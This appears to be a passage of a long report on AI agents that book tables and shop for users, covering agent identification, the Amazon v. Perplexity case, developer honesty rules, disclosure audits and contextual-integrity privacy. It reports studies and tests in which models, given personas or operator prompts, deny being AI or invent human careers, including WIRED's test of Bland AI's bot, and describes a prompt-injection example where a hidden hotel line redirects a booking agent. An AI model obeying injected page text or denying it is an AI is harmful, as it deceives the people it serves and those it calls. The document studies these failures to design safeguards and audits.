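The card networks' schemes cover payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature to show a shop that Visa has approved the agent. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, Ruth first confirms to her bank that the card is hers and sets limits on what the agent may spend. Mastercard then issues a substitute card number that works only for that agent, and checks the limits when the agent pays.

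Even a genuine payment may be for something Ruth never wanted. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest hotel room. The hotel hides a line on its page, written as if the user had changed their mind, that asks for a big suite. This attack, called prompt injection, works because AI models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from the text they are reading. A deceived agent would book the suite with a valid signature, perhaps within Ruth's spending limit.

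| Evidence | Proves the operator? | Proves the user? | Proves authority to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken introduction | No | No | No |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Only if the number is known to be the operator's | Only if the number is known to be the user's | No |
| Number registered to the operator | Yes | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | No |
| Card networks' schemes | Yes | That the cardholder enrolled the agent | Yes, within set limits |

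These methods let an agent prove who runs it, but they can't detect one that doesn't identify itself. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a website can infer very little from a missing signature.

### Resy's ban and the Strauss call

Resy, an American booking platform, has banned bots. In August 2026 it removed an entrepreneur from the platform because his agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a New York steakhouse, "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026). Yet Resy also takes bookings through ChatGPT and, according to *Resy*, an entry in Anthropic's directory of add-ons, through Claude. The platform therefore refuses only automation that it hasn't approved. An approved connection shows Resy which company is making a request and lets it limit the number of requests.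 It also lets Resy decide whose agents work, which is hard on users who have built their own.

Without such a connection, restaurants have to guess. A manager at the bar Double Chicken Please told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that she looked for jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers, invalid cards and accounts that booked prime time every weekend, but often couldn't be sure. These signs help identify resellers, but Ruth's agent would pass because it books one table with her real name and card.

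This difficulty also affects complaints about AI bookings, because a restaurant is more likely to notice that a booking came from an AI when something goes wrong with it. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, may still be right in saying that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five for a party of two. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, repeats her remark from Grub Street. The Guardian reported on 28 November that restaurants in Britain were getting automated enquiries by phone and online, but Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) found no comprehensive figures on the scale of the disruption there.

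*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes the best-known British case. Dave Strauss, who co-owns Bouchon Racine in London and answers its phone himself, took a call from a very realistic voice. He felt that something was slightly off and asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss argued with it, though it didn't argue back, and told it never to call him again.

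The agent answered honestly, but only because Strauss was suspicious enough to ask. Its reply, at least as Faisal quotes it, didn't say who ran it or who wanted the table. Kowalski (2026) reports in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that many people assumed the caller was Meta's Muse, which had just launched in Britain, but that nobody has confirmed this. Strauss therefore had no company to complain to. He could only tell the agent itself that he refused, and he couldn't know whether anyone would record it.

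Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, has responded by becoming "more analogue", and prime tables will be easier to get by phone. This should stop programs that only refresh web pages, but it won't stop agents that can make calls, as Strauss found.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on whether an agent must identify itself is about shopping. The AI start-up Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

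Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves openly. Comet sent the same User-Agent string as Google's Chrome browser, and so, according to the complaint, it "covertly poses as a human customer". Educated Guesswork argues that new browsers often imitate popular ones because many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari for this reason. This is a fair defence of borrowing names, but Chrome's string also includes "Chrome", and Comet could likewise have added its own name to the borrowed ones.

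In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of password-protected parts of Amazon. She found strong evidence that the agent entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already held in a 2016 case about the company Power Ventures that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then counts as unauthorised access.

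The same appeals court overturned Chesney's order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that Comet's user was accessing Amazon, since the assistant "is a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for sending an agent (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). On 10 September the court turned down a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

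The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and did not decide that agents may hide what they are. It noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon took up that suggestion on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Contract law could shift the risk to users, because they agreed to Amazon's terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects users, and warns that people may break such terms without knowing it.

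The ruling may also help other companies less than it appears to. Comet sends screenshots from the user's own computer to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, according to the passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Muse works from a virtual machine that Meta provides, so Meta would find it harder to argue that only the user had accessed Amazon.

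Amazon has already started blocking Muse. The weekend before Amazon filed the new complaint, Muse users who tried to shop there began to see a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to save customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

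### The business's choice and the user's

A business has good reasons to decide how customers may reach it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Restaurants also have to match staff to bookings, and an agent that reserves tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose later leaves two of them with an empty table. When agents constantly check a popular restaurant for openings, the restaurant still fills its tables, but diners without an agent lose their chance to book.

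Users have an interest in sending whatever helper they like. Executives have assistants to deal with shops and restaurants, and Educated Guesswork argues that agents could give many more people the same convenience. It also argues that a browser should put its user's wishes before the website's. Amazon sells adverts in its search results, and agents can skip them, so Amazon wants to know which visitors are agents partly to protect its income. The user's interest is strongest when she can't use the phone or the website herself, as with disabled users who rely on agents to make calls.

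Most of the restaurants' complaints are about behaviour, which restaurants can deal with directly. A deposit discourages speculative bookings from humans and agents alike. A limit on searches per account would have stopped the steakhouse agent without affecting Ruth's, which needs to look only once or twice. New York's 2024 law is similarly narrow. According to the National Restaurant Association (2025), it requires outside reservation sites to have a written agreement with a restaurant before listing its tables. The law is aimed at resellers, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that books a single table for its own user.

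Strauss objects for a different reason. He likes dealing with his customers himself and would get rid of online booking if he could, so a deposit would not satisfy him. He is entitled to run his restaurant that way, provided that people who can't phone have another way to book.

Identification will spread only if it benefits the agents that identify themselves honestly. Amazon has used robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away, to exclude two OpenAI bots by name, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. The file isn't legally binding, and it works only on bots that give their real names and obey it. If a signature mainly makes an agent easier to refuse, operators have a reason to leave it out, much as hang-ups give them a reason not to mention AI on the phone. Resy's approved connections offer a better incentive,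 because an agent that identifies itself can book a table.

### How far one refusal should reach

When Strauss told the caller never to ring again, he presumably meant more than that one errand. But unless the operator keeps a central list, another customer's agent could still call the same number. According to Kowalski, Meta's help page gives a limit of 20 Muse calls a day. If that limit applies to each user, it doesn't cap the number of calls one restaurant receives.

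Do-not-call registers do little to help businesses refuse calls from AI agents. The American register covers only sales calls to personal numbers. Britain has a register for companies, but it also covers only sales and marketing calls, so it doesn't apply to an agent booking a table.

The refusal should also apply to the operator's other calls to that number. To Strauss they all come from the same caller, and the operator can easily add a number to a list. The refusal shouldn't automatically apply to other operators, whose agents may behave better, although a shared register would save Strauss from repeating himself to each company.

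This rule has two problems. A tired waiter could, without the owner knowing, cut off every customer who uses that agent, so the operator should pause its calls and ask the owner to confirm. The rule would also block some calls that the restaurant wants. An agent calling to cancel Ruth's table prevents a no-show and should still get through. An agent calling for a disabled user who has no other way to book should also get through, if the operator checks that this is true.

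Google's opt-out for businesses comes closest to this rule, and it matters more now that Gemini can call from users' own numbers, which a restaurant can't block one by one. Grok Bot's provider says only that it may honour such requests. Meta appears to have announced no opt-out for Muse's calls, and its answer to Amazon suggests that asking may not be enough. On the web, Meta has agreed connections with British companies such as Sainsbury's and easyJet. According to Faisal, Muse uses a company's ordinary website if the company offers no connection. Declining to become a partner therefore doesn't opt a business out. Unlike Amazon, which had the engineers to enforce its refusal, a small restaurant depends on the operator to respect one.

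## Training and testing agents to admit that they are AI

When Dave Strauss asked the voice on his phone whether it was a bot, it truthfully said yes. The developer of the underlying AI model may have written a rule against denying being an AI and trained the model to follow it. The operator that built the calling product on that model may also have repeated the rule in its own instructions. Because Strauss had to ask, the calling software apparently didn't play an opening disclosure, a further safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

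### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic instructs Claude never to deceive "the human" into thinking that they are talking with a person. Claude must also "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when an operator has it play an AI character with another name and personality, such as a cheerful agent called Ava.

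The first half of that rule covers any human, but the second mentions only a user, and on a restaurant call the user is Ruth, not Tom. However, calling software typically feeds Tom's words to the model where a chatbot would receive its user's messages, so a rule about users may happen to protect him. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest with people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, which is a firmer basis for protecting Tom.

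The word "sincerely" allows for role-play, in which a person asks a character whether it is human and wants the character's answer. An agent can't reliably tell a joke from a real question on the phone, so its operator should have it treat every question about whether it is human as sincere.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), neither operators nor users can override the "root" rules at the top. The rules against lying and against pretending to be human are only user-level defaults. An operator or user can switch off the rule against lying, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI has since revised the document, for instance to add principles for teenage users, as OpenAI's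 *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced.

The default covers Tom, since the model "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties", either by stating something false or by withholding something important. But OpenAI defines that kind of withholding by its effect on the user's understanding, so it is less clear that the model must tell Tom it is an AI without being asked.

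In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a bot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. The approved answer is evasive about the model but still includes the words "I'm just a bot". The example doesn't settle what Fred should do if the operator tells it to claim to be human. Misleading people with a model's output may also break OpenAI's usage policies, and the operator could lose its account, but OpenAI can act only after somebody notices the deception.

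If Ruth orders her agent to tell Tom that it is human, Claude should refuse, while a model following OpenAI's default could obey. Letting Ruth switch off the default makes sense when it protects only her, as in a game she has set up herself, but much less sense when it protects Tom, who hasn't agreed to be misled.

### Teaching a model to recognise the question

Without further training, a language model may well claim to be human, because it learned to talk from text that humans wrote, and humans usually say no when asked whether they are robots.

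In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) used 100 different wordings to ask Blender, a research chatbot trained on a large collection of conversations, whether it was a machine. It denied it 70 times and confirmed it 8 times. When they gave it a persona that described itself as a chatbot, it confirmed it 43 times, denied it 28 times, and contradicted itself 25 times, as in "Yes, I am human. I am a chat bot".

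The commercial assistants of the time almost never claimed to be human, but they often failed to answer. Google Assistant confirmed that it wasn't human for 35 of the 100 wordings and Amazon's Alexa for 15. Thirteen of Alexa's confirmations were a joke in which it compared itself to the aurora borealis. These counts don't measure how often real users got a clear answer, because a rare wording counted as much as a common one like "Are you human?"

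The dataset contains 6,800 sentences, of which 2,720 ask whether the speaker is talking to a machine. Another 3,400 don't ask this, though many use similar words, as in "do you like robots?", and the remaining 680 are ambiguous. A company can use the dataset to train a classifier, a small program that spots the question and triggers a scripted honest reply. The best classifier sorted 95.5 per cent of the main test sentences correctly, but only 89.5 per cent of a harder set that paid online workers wrote later. It misclassified "please tell me you are a person", which people might naturally say to a suspicious caller.

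On a phone errand, an unnecessary "I'm an AI" wastes only a second of Tom's time, but if the classifier misses his question about whether he is talking to an AI, he may be left deceived even though he asked. The operator should therefore set the classifier to react to anything that might be that question.

Gros and colleagues also had 96 people rate possible replies on a seven-point scale. "I am a chatbot" scored 5.8 for trustworthiness, and "I am human" scored 2.3. The raters could see that a chatbot was speaking, so, unlike Tom, they could recognise the second reply as a lie. Adding the maker's name and the bot's purpose to "I am a chatbot" made no clear difference to trust, but the reply seemed a little less friendly without them.

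Developers now try to train models to admit that they are AI. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training examples and to rank responses. In outline, the model writes several answers to a question such as "Am I talking to a real person?", a system ranks them by how well they follow the written rule, and further training makes the better answers more likely.

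Gausen and colleagues suggest also training models on prompts with instructions to hide that they are AI. A model could then learn that an operator may change its name and style but not its honesty about being an AI. They warn that rewarding disclosure may teach a model only the habit of starting sentences with "As an AI", and that outsiders find it hard to check what a model has learned.

### What an operator's instructions can undo

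Before each call, the operator gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its name, job and manner. In June 2024, the magazine WIRED reported that such instructions could easily make a phone agent lie. It tested the public demonstration bot of Bland AI, a San Francisco start-up that sold phone agents to businesses. The bot followed WIRED's instructions to call an imaginary 14-year-old patient on behalf of a skin clinic, ask her to send photographs of her upper thigh, and say that it was human. In later tests, it denied being an AI without being told to.

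Bland AI replied that its customers were businesses that would use the agents for specific tasks in controlled settings. This reasonably addresses the worry that a stranger could misuse the demonstration bot, but it doesn't help people who answer calls from those businesses, because the businesses write the agents' instructions.

WIRED's tests showed that the lie was possible but did not measure how common it was. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how a professional role affected whether 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed that they were AI. Diep gave each model the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small-business owner or a classical musician, then asked it four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. For comparison, each model also answered with no role and as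 an ordinary AI assistant.

In the two neutral conditions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers. In the professional roles they did so in 36.2 per cent, ranging from 60.1 per cent for the financial adviser to 24 per cent for the neurosurgeon. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Averages for individual models in the professional roles ranged from 2.8 to 74.2 per cent, and larger models weren't reliably more likely to acknowledge being AI.

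Diep never asked directly whether the model was an AI, so an answer could fail this test without containing a denial. The prompts also made failure more likely. The neurosurgeon prompt included 25 years of experience, while a booking agent can do its job without an invented career. Still, a friendly receptionist might well ask Ruth's agent how long it has worked for her, and an agent playing "Ava, Ruth's assistant" could easily make up an answer.

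In a second experiment, Diep changed a few words of the neurosurgeon prompt to see what would bring the honesty back.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers acknowledging AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added: "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

A general appeal to honesty did very little, perhaps because the models didn't connect it with their role, but the specific instruction nearly tripled the rate at which they admitted to being AI. Twelve of the 16 models improved by more than ten percentage points, while the rate for one fell by eight points. An operator therefore has to test the wording on the model it uses.

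Gausen and colleagues asked models directly whether they were AI, in text and in speech. In text, they combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 system prompts and repeated each pair ten times, for 7,000 tests of each of six models. For the two models that also accept speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, six synthetic voices asked the questions, for 42,000 tests of each model.

With a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, most models admitted to being AI nearly every time, but EVI admitted it much less often. A prompt such as "You are Sarah, a 28-year-old female" lowered the rate to below half for most of the models tested in text. Adding a 200-word description of the character's personality generally lowered the rate further, even though the description didn't mention AI. When the prompt forbade the model to say it was an AI, every model tested in text admitted it in fewer than 1.5 per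 cent of tests.

The researchers then added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the prompts for GPT-4o and EVI. When the prompt also forbade disclosure, the disclosure rate stayed below 25 per cent and was often zero. Diep's similar sentence had worked far better, probably because the rest of that prompt contained no instruction to hide being an AI. Such a sentence can therefore help an honest operator, but it does almost nothing to stop a dishonest one. It may also fail for an honest operator if the software copies Ruth's wishes into the prompt and one of them is "don't let on that you're a bot".

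GPT-4o admitted to being an AI more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed, so a company can't test its agent by typing and assume that the phone version will behave the same. The spoken tests also differed from real calls, because each was a single question in English, with no booking to make and no suspicious listener asking again. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that a model's honesty as a plain assistant is poor evidence of its honesty under a product's own prompt.

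### Playing a fixed opening line

A fixed opening line avoids most of these problems. The operator writes it once, and the calling software plays it when somebody picks up, before the model speaks. No persona can change it. If the customer can't edit it either, as under Grok Bot's terms, the call opens with the same line even if Ruth wants to pass for human.

Tom may still not hear the disclosure line. He may talk over it to say "Hold on a minute", or it may play to an automated menu before he comes on. The software should therefore wait for a human voice before playing it, and play it again when a new person joins. The model also needs a record of the line's wording. Otherwise, when Tom asks, "Did you say AI?", an agent with a human-sounding persona might tell him he misheard.

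A fixed disclosure line can't answer questions later in the call, and an operator that wants to deceive people can delete it. Gausen and colleagues want the model itself to be honest because an operator can't remove that honesty as easily. An honest operator needs both the fixed line to disclose the AI before anyone asks and the trained model to answer questions.

### What an audit should measure

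Auditors could test an operator's agent by having the finished product carry out ordinary errands that involve calling numbers testers answer. The agent would use the same voice, prompt and calling software as on real calls, and would have no obvious sign that it was being tested. This would be a better audit than reading the operator's system prompt and listening to one sample call, which reveals little about how the agent behaves on thousands of others.

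The simplest measurement is the number of seconds between the tester's "hello" and the word "AI". A sensible standard is for the agent to disclose that it is an AI in its first sentence, before the tester has given any information or written anything down. Testers should sometimes interrupt the opening line, put the agent on hold or pass the phone to a colleague, because the disclosure is most likely to be skipped or missed at those moments.

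A transcript can't show whether the listener understood that the caller was an AI. An agent may call itself a "virtual assistant" within two seconds, and the listener may still think it is a human secretary. The auditor should therefore ask people straight after the call who or what they were talking to. These people would have to agree beforehand to take test calls from both humans and agents, without being told which were which. Some should answer in a noisy kitchen, and some should have a different first language from the agent's, because disclosures also need to work outside a quiet office.

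Testers should then ask about the agent's identity in several ways. Gausen and colleagues don't require a model to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its childhood or how many cats it has, because those questions only imply that it is human. This is reasonable for a companion chatbot, but a phone agent needs a stricter rule. If a receptionist asks where Ava grew up and Ava says Leeds, the receptionist has good reason to believe that Ava is a person, so the audit should count any invented human detail as a denial. Testers should also repeat the question late in a long call and press the agent when it answers, as Strauss did, because a model may change its answer under more pressure than a single question creates.

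In another set of calls, the user should first ask the agent to hide that it is an AI, for example with "Say you're my sister" or "They hang up on bots, so don't mention it." To pass, the agent should tell the user that it won't hide what it is, and then disclose as usual. The auditor should also repeat some calls with the fixed opening line switched off and a system prompt that orders the agent to claim to be human. This would show whether the model is honest without the opening line.

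### How many test calls are enough

Suppose an operator says that its agent falsely denies being an AI in fewer than 1 per cent of the calls on which someone asks. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of hearing no false denials in *n* test calls would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 100 calls, this is 37 per cent, so a perfect record over 100 calls is weak evidence for the operator's claim. The chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 calls. An auditor who makes about 300 calls and hears no false denials can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent.

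If the auditor hears no denials, dividing three by the number of calls gives roughly the highest denial rate that is still plausible. Showing the same thing takes 473 calls if the auditor hears one denial and 628 if there are two. The auditor has to choose the number of calls in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

Even a fairly honest agent can fail this test. An agent that denies being an AI on 0.5 per cent of calls meets the standard, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 calls without a denial. At a denial rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

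The calculation also assumes that the test calls are independent and resemble the calls the agent will make in use. Asking the same question five times on one call doesn't count as five calls, because the agent's first answer influences the rest. Pooling results from different situations can hide a problem in one of them. If the auditor divides 300 calls equally among five situations, 60 calls without a denial in one situation rule out only denial rates above about 5 per cent there. An operator that wants to show a denial rate below 1 per cent when users ask for concealment needs about 300 calls in which users do so.

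Auditors will probably use an AI model to grade the transcripts, and its mistakes matter when the rate being measured is so low. The grader that Gausen and colleagues used agreed with human judges on 198 of 200 answers and marked an honest disclosure as a failure in the other two. At the same error rate, it would wrongly fail about six of 300 calls by a perfectly honest agent, so a person has to check every failure it reports. Someone should also check a sample of the passes, since a grader that missed real denials would make the agent look more honest than it is.

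At five minutes each, 300 calls take 25 hours, which is a small expense for a company whose agent phones businesses all day. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent would still falsely deny being an AI 10,000 times in every million calls on which somebody asks, so a large operator should aim lower. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 calls without a denial. Diep recommends testing again whenever the model or its prompt changes. For a product that changes every few weeks, the repeat tests could easily cost more than the first audit.

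## Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy

An agent that discloses it is an AI can still tell Tom too much about Ruth. To judge what an agent should share, researchers who study AI agents often use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that personal information may be shared as long as the way it is shared suits the setting. Nissenbaum writes in her 2010 book, quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, that people have "a right to appropriate flow of personal information".

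Nissenbaum first wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. According to Radics (2009), in a set of course slides titled *Privacy in Context*, American privacy law then had three guiding principles: restraining intrusive government agents, restricting access to sensitive information, and keeping outsiders away from private places. A supermarket that logs purchases on a loyalty card breaks none of them. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that such monitoring can still violate privacy, because each part of life has its own rules about information. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have different standards of justice.

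*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) summarises the two kinds of norm, or rule, that the 2004 article described. Norms of appropriateness govern which information people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on. Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes a single kind of norm with five parameters.

### The five parameters

Suppose Ruth's agent tells Tom that one of her guests uses a wheelchair, so that he can keep a table with enough room. The parameters of this flow are:

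- the sender: Ruth, speaking through her agent
- the recipient: the restaurant, for which Tom takes bookings
- the person concerned, whom Nissenbaum calls the subject: the guest
- the type of information: a need for space at the table
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes: the restaurant needs it to seat the guest

This flow is proper, but changing any one parameter can turn it into a violation.

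| Parameter changed | New flow | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The guest's physiotherapist tells Tom | Patients expect their therapists to keep quiet, even about useful facts |
| Recipient | The agent tells the guest's employer, while asking it to suggest a restaurant | The employer may not know, and has no part in the dinner |
| Person concerned | The agent tells Tom about a guest in another customer's party | That guest never expected Ruth's agent to speak about them |
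| Type of information | The agent gives Tom the guest's diagnosis | The table depends on the wheelchair, not the illness |
| Transmission principle | The agent tells Tom in return for a discount | Ruth is selling a fact about her guest |

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Extracts from the book posted by Internet2, an American research-network consortium, list many examples: information may pass in confidence, by consent, for money, in exchange for other information, or because the recipient needs it or can compel the sender to give it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, uses this parameter to explain why people object to being watched by camera in places where anyone could see them anyway. Passers-by can look back at each other, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

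A complete norm covers all five parameters. "Don't share health information" covers only one, and an agent that followed it would hide the wheelchair from Tom and a list of medicines from a paramedic. Nissenbaum also cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, which supported the view that people interpret a data practice differently when its description leaves out a parameter.

Five parameters may be too few. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with Nissenbaum, urged her to add a sixth, how the recipient uses the information. If the restaurant takes Ruth's number to confirm her table and later texts her special offers, it has changed how it uses the number without giving it to anyone new. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded".

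### Where the norms come from

Norms belong to what Nissenbaum calls contexts, which are areas of social life such as health care, education and friendship. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes. A context isn't tied to a place, so two doctors who discuss a patient over dinner at a restaurant still owe that patient confidentiality. Some norms come from laws or professional oaths, and others are unwritten habits, such as not asking colleagues what they earn.

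Many norms call for information to flow. Tenants show landlords their finances, and lawyers tell clients about their qualifications. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), Nissenbaum's concept of privacy may be the only one that includes such norms. Even the privacy rule of HIPAA, America's main health-privacy law, contains many permissions. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the rule's clauses and worked with 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. These counts don't measure the clauses' relative importance, since one broad ban can outweigh dozens of permissions.

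The purpose of a context helps explain why its norms deserve respect. Medical confidentiality, for example, helps protect the health of patients and other people, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Protecting health can also justify an exception, as when doctors report certain infectious diseases to health officials.

New technology often breaks norms, and Nissenbaum's 2010 book gives a nine-step procedure, grouped into three stages, for deciding whether a particular break is justified. The procedure can be applied to the live transcript that some calling agents give their users.

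1. The evaluator compares the new flow with the old one. When Ruth rang the restaurant herself, Tom's words reached only her, and she kept no record. Now the operator receives them too, and Ruth gets a written copy.
2. The evaluator notes any departure from settled norms. Here the recipients and the terms have both changed, so the transcript is a "prima facie" violation, which means that it counts as one unless somebody can justify it.
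3. The evaluator judges the new practice against the old by who gains and loses, by its effects on freedom, fairness and power, and by how well it serves the purposes of the context.

The transcript lets Ruth catch a wrong date, which helps the restaurant as well. But it gives a company a record of what a waiter said at work, and he had little chance to refuse. Ruth could reasonably keep the transcript until the dinner is over, provided that Tom knows about it. The operator shouldn't keep his words to train its models, because that does very little for Ruth or the restaurant.

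### Secrecy, control and data minimisation

Now suppose the agent rings Ruth's dental surgery to move an appointment, and the receptionist asks whether she has started any new medicines. She has, and the agent has read about it in her email. Ruth has left no instructions about sharing this.

If privacy is secrecy, Ruth loses some privacy when the agent answers, however much good the answer does. The legal scholar Gavison came close to this view when she called privacy "a limitation of others' access to an individual", as quoted in Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The same slides quote the philosopher Charles Fried, who defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". On Fried's view, answering would violate Ruth's privacy only if she had not consented.

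Data minimisation leads to a third conclusion, that the agent should decline to answer even if Ruth wouldn't mind, because moving an appointment takes only a name and a date. Under contextual integrity, the answer is proper and she loses no privacy, because patients routinely tell dental surgeries about their medicines, in confidence, so that the dentist can treat them safely.

A defender of minimisation could reply that the real purpose is safe treatment, which requires the information. That is fair, but somebody then has to decide which purpose applies, and the dental context is a better guide than the wording of Ruth's errand. Contextual integrity also has a difficulty here, because patients normally choose for themselves whether to answer such a question. The norm may therefore include Ruth's agreement, so an agent that can reach her has a good reason to ask.

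Treating privacy as control can also permit too much. If Ruth once accepted terms that let the operator share health details with "partners", she has formally consented to an advertiser learning about her medicines, even though the advertiser is still the wrong recipient under contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer notices can't fix the consent model, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree.

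She objects to defining privacy as secrecy because that makes privacy look like an obstacle to everything else. Under that definition, Ruth would give up some privacy each time she gave a restaurant her name, but she gives up none if privacy means that information flows appropriately.

### The norms in logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expresses part of the theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened earlier and what must happen later. In the model, people in particular roles send each other messages about someone, and each message adds to what its recipient knows. A program can check each message in the history against the norms.

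A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds, while a negative norm forbids it unless some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the two combine. A message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. With P for positive norms and N for negative ones:

acceptable = (P1 or P2 or …) and (N1 and N2 and …)

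Imagine that restaurant bookings had just two norms:

- P1: the sender is a customer, *and* the recipient takes bookings, *and* the person concerned is in the customer's party, *and* the information is an access need.
- N1: *if* the information concerns health, *then* the person concerned has agreed at some earlier time.

The types of information form a hierarchy, so if an access need counts as a kind of health information, N1 also applies to the wheelchair. If the guest agreed last week that Ruth could mention it, the agent's message satisfies both norms. If the guest never agreed, the message satisfies P1 but violates N1. If the agent gives the guest's diagnosis, the message fails even with the guest's agreement, because no positive norm covers a diagnosis.

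Norms can also refer to the future. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) gives an example from American banking law, which requires a bank that shares a customer's private details with an outside company to notify the customer before or afterwards. A program can't determine at the moment of sharing whether a notice will follow, so it has to check the records again later.

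Programs cannot check every condition. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a death if it suspects a crime, but that suspicion may not appear in the records, so Datta and colleagues leave such conditions to human auditors. Even so, later researchers wrote out every disclosure clause of HIPAA's privacy rule and of the banking law in logic, according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016).

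The logic can check whether a message follows the norms, but not whether the norms are good. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that it also assumes explicit norms, familiar contexts and a definite role for each person. Phone calls rarely meet all these assumptions. If Tom asks whether the dinner is a special occasion, he may be asking as a waiter who could bring a cake or as a friendly stranger, and the program would have to determine which.

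### Unjust and disputed norms

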